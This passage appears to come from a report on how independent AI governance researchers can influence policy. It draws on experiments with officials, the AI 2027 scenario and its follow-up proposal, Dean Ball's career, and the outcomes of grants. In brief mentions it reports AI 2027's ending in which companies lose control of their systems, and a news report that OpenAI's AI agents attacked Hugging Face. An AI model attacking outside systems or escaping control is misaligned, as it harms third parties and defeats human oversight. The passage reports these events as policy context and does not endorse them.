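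In this experiment, research changed what governments did, and the change lasted more than a year. But tax letters are cheap and uncontroversial, and the mayors heard about them at their own national association's convention, from a team that included researchers at Harvard and Columbia. Hjort and colleagues point out that mayors might respond differently to the same information from another source. The researchers also didn't have to find a way to reach the mayors, who were already at the convention.

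The most detailed evidence on which features of research matter to officials comes from the People Lab, a research group at Harvard. In *What policymakers want*, Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026) showed 1,713 US local government workers pairs of imaginary programmes on housing, crime or staff wellbeing. A table listed 15 randomly varied features of each programme and its evaluation. Participants chose which programme, if any, they would recommend. The figures below show how much each change in a feature raised the chance of a recommendation.

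| Change in the description | Effect (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| Large effect instead of no effect | 28 |
| Favourable instead of unfavourable politics | 8.9 |
| Low instead of high cost | 5.7 |
| Fits existing processes instead of needing new ones | 5.4 |
| Statistically significant instead of insignificant | 4.2 |
| About 5,000 people studied instead of 20 | 3.2 |
| Randomised experiment instead of focus group | 2.2 (not significant) |

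Officials cared a great deal about how well a programme worked and very little about how strong the evidence was, which is bad news for careful researchers, whoever employs them. They even judged a study's methods to be sounder when it reported a large effect, although the size of the effect was unrelated to the methods. They also found a large effect over 10 points more persuasive as a percentage change than as a difference in percentage points. For example, a fall in evictions from 6% to 3% would be more persuasive as "50% lower" than as "3 percentage points lower".

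The evidence on local context is mixed. In the People Lab's experiment, a study's location made little difference. But Vivalt, Coville and KC (2024), who ran a choice experiment with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, found that policymakers would accept a programme with a 5.4-point smaller effect on enrolment if a local expert recommended it. They valued evaluations from their own country about as much. The Brazilian officials also seem to have valued large samples more than the American ones did, possibly because the Brazilians saw only a study's size and location, while the Americans had 15 features to consider.

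The American sample is a weak guide to national AI policy. Only 0.7% of the people the researchers emailed responded, 2.5% of participants held elected office, and participants' choices had no consequences. The experiment also can't show how much the author's name matters compared with the 15 features, because the author was not one of them.

### What a researcher without an affiliation can supply

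None of these experiments concerned AI policy, and none tested an author with no affiliation. The closest comparisons are between universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, so any estimate for independent researchers is a guess. Independent researchers probably don't get the bonus that academics get, but they may avoid whatever part of the think tank penalty is due to think tanks' politics. That would put them somewhere between a professor and a partisan think tank. But officials might instead see an unknown author as an amateur, or as an advocate if they learn that the grant came from a fund set up to reduce risks from AI.

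A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could show civil servants the same memo on reporting AI accidents under the name of a university, GovAI or a person with no institution, and compare how often they ask for more information. Until someone runs this test, the safest approach for independent researchers is probably to attach a more established name to their work, for instance by writing with a professor. The Spanish results suggest choosing a co-author whom officials on both political sides will accept, especially since García-Hombrados and colleagues expect the messenger's politics to matter more when the evidence is politically disputed.

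Relationships take longer to build, but much of what the Congress project did depends more on time and skill than on having an employer. Its staff asked what an office needed before offering anything, which fits Segerie's claim that being useful builds trust. One person could do the same with a few offices, but couldn't easily get the introductions the project had or match the work of the staff who kept in touch with offices.

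Independent researchers have the most control over content. Officials in the People Lab's experiment most valued a large measured effect, but AI governance researchers can seldom report one because governments haven't tried most of the proposed rules. For example, nobody can yet report that an accident-reporting law cut AI accidents by a third. But a researcher can estimate what the law would cost and work out whether an existing agency could run it using a reporting system it already has. Officials rarely get this kind of help. Spohn and colleagues used a language model to examine nearly 16,000 policy research documents and found that only about 30% gave a programme's cost and fewer than 12% mentioned the political context. Researchers can often find information about costs and existing systems in public records, but to learn who would support or oppose the law, they usually have to talk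 to people in government.

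## What independent researchers and grant recipients have achieved

None of the experiments tested an author without an affiliation, so the most direct evidence is what particular people and papers have achieved. The best-known possible example is *AI 2027*, a scenario of about 50 pages that came out in April 2025 and reached US Vice President JD Vance. It describes, month by month, a future in which AI companies automate their own research in 2027. In one ending they keep racing and lose control of their systems, and in the other the US government slows them down.

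### How independent AI 2027 was

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote "AI 2027" with help from the blogger Scott Alexander. It came out of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit with its own staff, so it isn't independent research in the strict sense. The nonprofit gets most of its money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one major donor.

The team also had unusually good contacts. Kokotajlo had been a governance researcher at OpenAI and was known for criticising the company after leaving. Larsen had helped run the LTFF and founded the Center for AI Policy, the advocacy group that Green-Lowe later led. According to the AI Futures Project's fundraising page, the team consulted advisers with policy and communications experience before its most important decisions.

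By September 2025 the group had received $1.44 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $3.05 million from private donors, together about as much as 105 average LTFF grants. The money arrived after *AI 2027* came out, so it is better seen as a result of the scenario's success than as its cause.

Promotion mattered as well. The scenario's website had about a million visitors, and Kokotajlo gave interviews on popular podcasts, including one with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, published on 15 May as *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025). Austin Chen, who approved the project's page on the funding platform Manifund, was a bit unimpressed by an early version, partly because too many people seemed to have shaped the writing and the website. He thought the launch version was much better. A lone researcher with equally good forecasts might have had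 to publish something closer to the early version.

*AI 2027* is still useful evidence because a small, new group produced it. Its success suggests that researchers can reach top government officials without an established think tank's name, at least if they have strong personal reputations and plenty of help.

### Whether being read changed anything

There is good evidence that Vance read the scenario. He told Douthat so in an interview later that month, and Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* also reports it. When Douthat asked about pausing AI development, Vance was unsure, because China might not pause too.

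People who follow AI policy disagreed about how to interpret this answer. One critic thought *AI 2027* had failed completely, since Vance still saw a pause mainly as something that could make the United States lose its race with China. Others replied that Washington had seen new technologies as a contest with China for over a decade, so it was remarkable for a vice president to take the idea of a pause seriously. A more cautious group pointed out that engaging with a paper is very different from changing the administration's priorities.

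The cautious view of these researchers' influence has held up best. In September 2026, Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Reading *AI 2027* may have left him more interested in oversight than he would otherwise have been, but there is no public sign that it changed a decision.

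Some supporters concluded that the team should do less research and spend more time meeting the few hundred people who matter most. The team was already doing some of this through tabletop exercises, in which 8 to 14 people spend about four hours playing roles such as the US president or the head of an AI company. By its 2025 fundraising, it had run about 35 and planned several for senior officials in Washington. Participants mostly liked them, and two said the exercise had led them to change career path, which is encouraging for a training exercise but isn't a policy change.

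### The group's 2026 proposal

The team spent most of the next year on a recommendation. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence (AI that is better than the best humans at everything) until 2040. The plan, which the group calls Plan A, would make all AI research public so that each country could check that the other was keeping to the deal. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was still good to recommend the right policy to an audience that probably wouldn't listen.

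Part of the audience did listen. On 30 September 2026, Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley. The spoken statement (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*) was much narrower than Plan A and did not include a deal with China. Kokotajlo recommended far more transparency from AI companies and cutting the share of computing power that OpenAI and Anthropic use for AI research and development from around half to perhaps 10%.

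However, the timing makes it hard to credit the proposal for the invitation. *AI 2040* came out on 9 July, and news broke the same month that OpenAI's AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Kokotajlo used the attack as an example throughout the testimony. In an August Lawfare interview, the host noted that the attack had led Kokotajlo to raise the estimated chance of something like Plan A from 15% to 18%, and to lower the estimated chance that the government would simply let companies race from 30% to 20%. A petition from about 1,000 AI company employees, who wanted governments to be able to slow AI development, also encouraged Kokotajlo. Senators had good reasons to want to hear from a witness about losing control of AI, whether or not they had read *AI 2040*.

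The White House was less receptive. Five days before the hearing, *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) reported President Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is". No government has adopted Plan A.

Kokotajlo has also had second thoughts about the proposal. Almost nothing important happens in it until the deal with China, and Kokotajlo now thinks serious regulation at home should probably come first. The researcher Richard Ngo objected that the group's work reinforces the idea of a race with China, much as the critic of *AI 2027* had feared. Kokotajlo said Ngo might be right, but that the group had wanted to start from how policymakers already think. Researchers who write for officials risk reinforcing such ideas, whether or not they have an employer.

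### Dean Ball's route to the White House

Dean Ball is a better example of someone whose own writing led to influence. He started an AI policy newsletter, *Hyperdimensional*, and was advising the White House 15 months later. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed him for The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*, described Ball as taking a leap of faith by quitting his job to write full-time, though the dates suggest the move was less risky than that.

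| Date | What Ball did |
| --- | --- |
| Roughly 2014 to 2023 | Worked at think tanks and policy foundations, mostly managing programmes |
| September 2023 | Wrote a conference paper on AI and political theory |
| 8 January 2024 | Was turned down for a promising job |
| 9 January 2024 | Started *Hyperdimensional* |
| Around spring 2024 | Became a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a university research centre |
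| November 2024 | Published policy suggestions for the incoming administration |
| April 2025 | Joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) |
| August 2025 | Left government and joined the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank |
| June 2026 | Announced a move to OpenAI |

When Ball started the newsletter, the Alexander Hamilton Institute, where he sat on the board, still described him as a senior program manager at Stanford's Hoover Institution. He therefore began self-publishing before the Mercatus fellowship and the White House post, but after about a decade in think tanks. He doesn't seem to have ever lived on a personal grant.

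The newsletter did something that Ball's jobs hadn't. He had no formal background in policy writing, and in Foundation for American Innovation's *One Down, Many To Go* (2024) he recalls deciding, after the rejection, that the only way forward was to write every week somewhere he controlled. The newsletter grew from 40 subscribers to well over 3,200 by December 2024. That is far fewer than *AI 2027*'s million visitors, but some of the subscribers were in a position to influence policy.

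Labenz credits Ball's early criticism of SB 1047, a proposed AI safety law in California, with attracting other critics and eventually leading to several rounds of revisions. This is probably the closest case here to self-published work changing an official text. But Labenz is a friendly interviewer, and many companies and researchers were also pressing for changes to the bill.

Ball never applied for the White House job. After the November post, people he knew who were joining the administration contacted him, and he eventually spoke to Michael Kratsios, who was about to lead OSTP. Arranging the job then took months. OSTP has a small, inflexible budget, so many of its staff come through another part of government, a nonprofit or a university. An independent researcher with the same offer might have found it harder to accept.

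Ball had far more influence in government than a newsletter could give him. OSTP led the work on the administration's AI Action Plan, and Ball said in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan* that he "held the pen" for most of it. When agencies asked for conflicting changes, the person drafting the text resolved the conflict.

Ball's experience in government supports doing independent work first. He told Labenz that people entering a policy role should already have nearly all their ideas worked out, because they will have no time to develop them there. He typically had 30 to 40 unread messages, many asking him to read something or meet someone, and an unknown researcher's email would have to compete with these. He also said he hadn't learned tremendously more about what goes on inside the leading AI companies than Labenz knew from outside.

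Ball's politics helped too. He started writing because he feared that the government would use AI as an excuse to control computing, and he joined an administration that largely shared this fear. An equally good writer who favored strict regulation might never have been offered the job.

### A project that stopped early

The ideal test case would be one person, living on grants, whose work demonstrably changed a law, an official text or a company's policy on AI, but there doesn't seem to be a publicly documented example. There is a detailed account of how an independent project can fail before its work reaches anyone in government.

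In *So You Want to Contribute to AI Governance Research* (2026), a writer with a background in policy and international relations describes following the common advice to find a useful project and just start. Near the end of a contract job, the writer looked through projects listed by research fellowships, contacted the researchers running them, and chose a question about AI and biosecurity from a list. The writer defined the scope and mapped the relevant regulations while talking to several experts, then dropped the project after learning that someone at an organisation was already working on a nearly identical topic. That work wasn't public, and none of the experts had known about it.

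This is a clear example of a disadvantage unrelated to talent. Salaried researchers hear about unpublished work from colleagues and at conferences, although the experts in this case had jobs and still didn't know about the project. The writer suggests that people who take a question from a public list leave a dated comment there, and that fellowships introduce rejected applicants to each other so they can work together. Dated comments would take little effort, but they would have revealed this project only if the organisation had left one.

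Aaron Scher, who was reading applications from AI governance researchers at the time, replied that the overlap mattered less than the writer thought. Scher mainly wants to know whether applicants have already done relevant work successfully, and wouldn't hold it against them if someone else released something similar at the same time, as long as their work wasn't plagiarised and added something new. Several teams working on one question can also produce better answers than one team. Scher regards high-quality single-author work as an especially strong signal.

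The writer answered that there was only preparatory work to show, and that ignoring the other paper wasn't realistic. Both can be right because they have different goals in mind. A second paper on the same question can still get its author a job, but an official who already has the first may learn little from it.

The writer also described a circular problem, in which fellowship programs want to see earlier work from people who need a fellowship's mentoring to produce it. Scher suggested short research competitions and advised people to spend a couple of hours reading the literature and planning before asking an established researcher for feedback. Most of the requests Scher gets come from people who have spent less than half an hour on the idea.

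### Where career grants have led

The LTFF's managers similarly argued for supporting people with no track record, on the grounds that independent work gives employers something to judge. Scher's reply suggests that at least one employer does judge candidates by such work.

Coefficient Giving describes four past recipients of its career grants, all of whom went on to work at institutions:

- Alexandra Souly left a software job at Microsoft, took a master's degree in machine learning, and now tests AI models at the UK government's AI Security Institute.
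- Bryce Cai planned to study technical AI safety alone, but switched to an internship at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, which then hired him.
- Robi Rahman spent four months on part-time study and internships, then worked at the research group Epoch AI before joining the governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.
- Cecil Abungu moved from constitutional law to AI governance during a year split between two research institutes, and later received a second grant for a PhD at Cambridge.

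Souly works closest to government decisions, because the institute examines leading AI models before companies release them. But the grant paid for a degree and a summer of study, and any influence comes from the job that followed. Of the four grants, only Abungu's clearly began with governance research, and he spent that first year inside institutions. Cai dropped his independent plan as soon as he had a better option.

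Cai also gives a rare estimate of what would have happened without the grant. He thinks his move into AI safety would have taken several months longer. Saving that time is a real benefit, but it is much smaller than the whole value of his later work, so crediting all of that work to the grant would overstate its effect.

### What success stories leave out

Coefficient Giving chose these four people, presumably because things went well for them. A funder that had made 200 such grants could find four good stories whether 180 recipients had moved into useful jobs or only ten had. The page shows that a grant can lead to a relevant job, but not how often this happens.

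Public grant lists do include failures, but they usually record what a person planned to do, not what came of it. For example, when the LTFF listed its grant for research on international AI standards, it didn't report whether anyone who writes standards read the research.

The lack of a documented success is weaker evidence of failure here than it would be in a field where people publish everything, because some of this work is confidential. Nearly all of the LTFF's policy applicants wanted their grants kept private, according to Habryka, and Segerie's most useful memos were never meant for publication. An independent researcher may have supplied a sentence that is now in a law without the public knowing.

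The influence of think tanks on policy is also hard to show. 80,000 Hours presents the Center for Security and Emerging Technology as a success, pointing to the testimony to Congress, the White House appointment, and major news stories about the need for AI regulation that cited its reports. This is a much stronger public record than any independent AI governance researcher seems to have. But like the records of Kokotajlo and Ball, it consists of attention and a job, and doesn't show which rules would have been different without the centre. 80,000 Hours itself says that when a policy passes, it is usually hard to know whether particular research made a difference, or even whether the policy was good.

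A fairer comparison would follow all applicants, including those who were rejected. The LTFF may have unintentionally made this possible. Its acceptance rate roughly halved within about two years, largely because money was short, so some of the people it rejected in late 2023 were probably as promising as people it had funded in 2022. EA Funds could check how many from each group now work in government or have had their work cited in official documents. AI policy jobs became more common over the same period, which would make the results harder to interpret, but they would still be better evidence of a grant's value than four more success stories.
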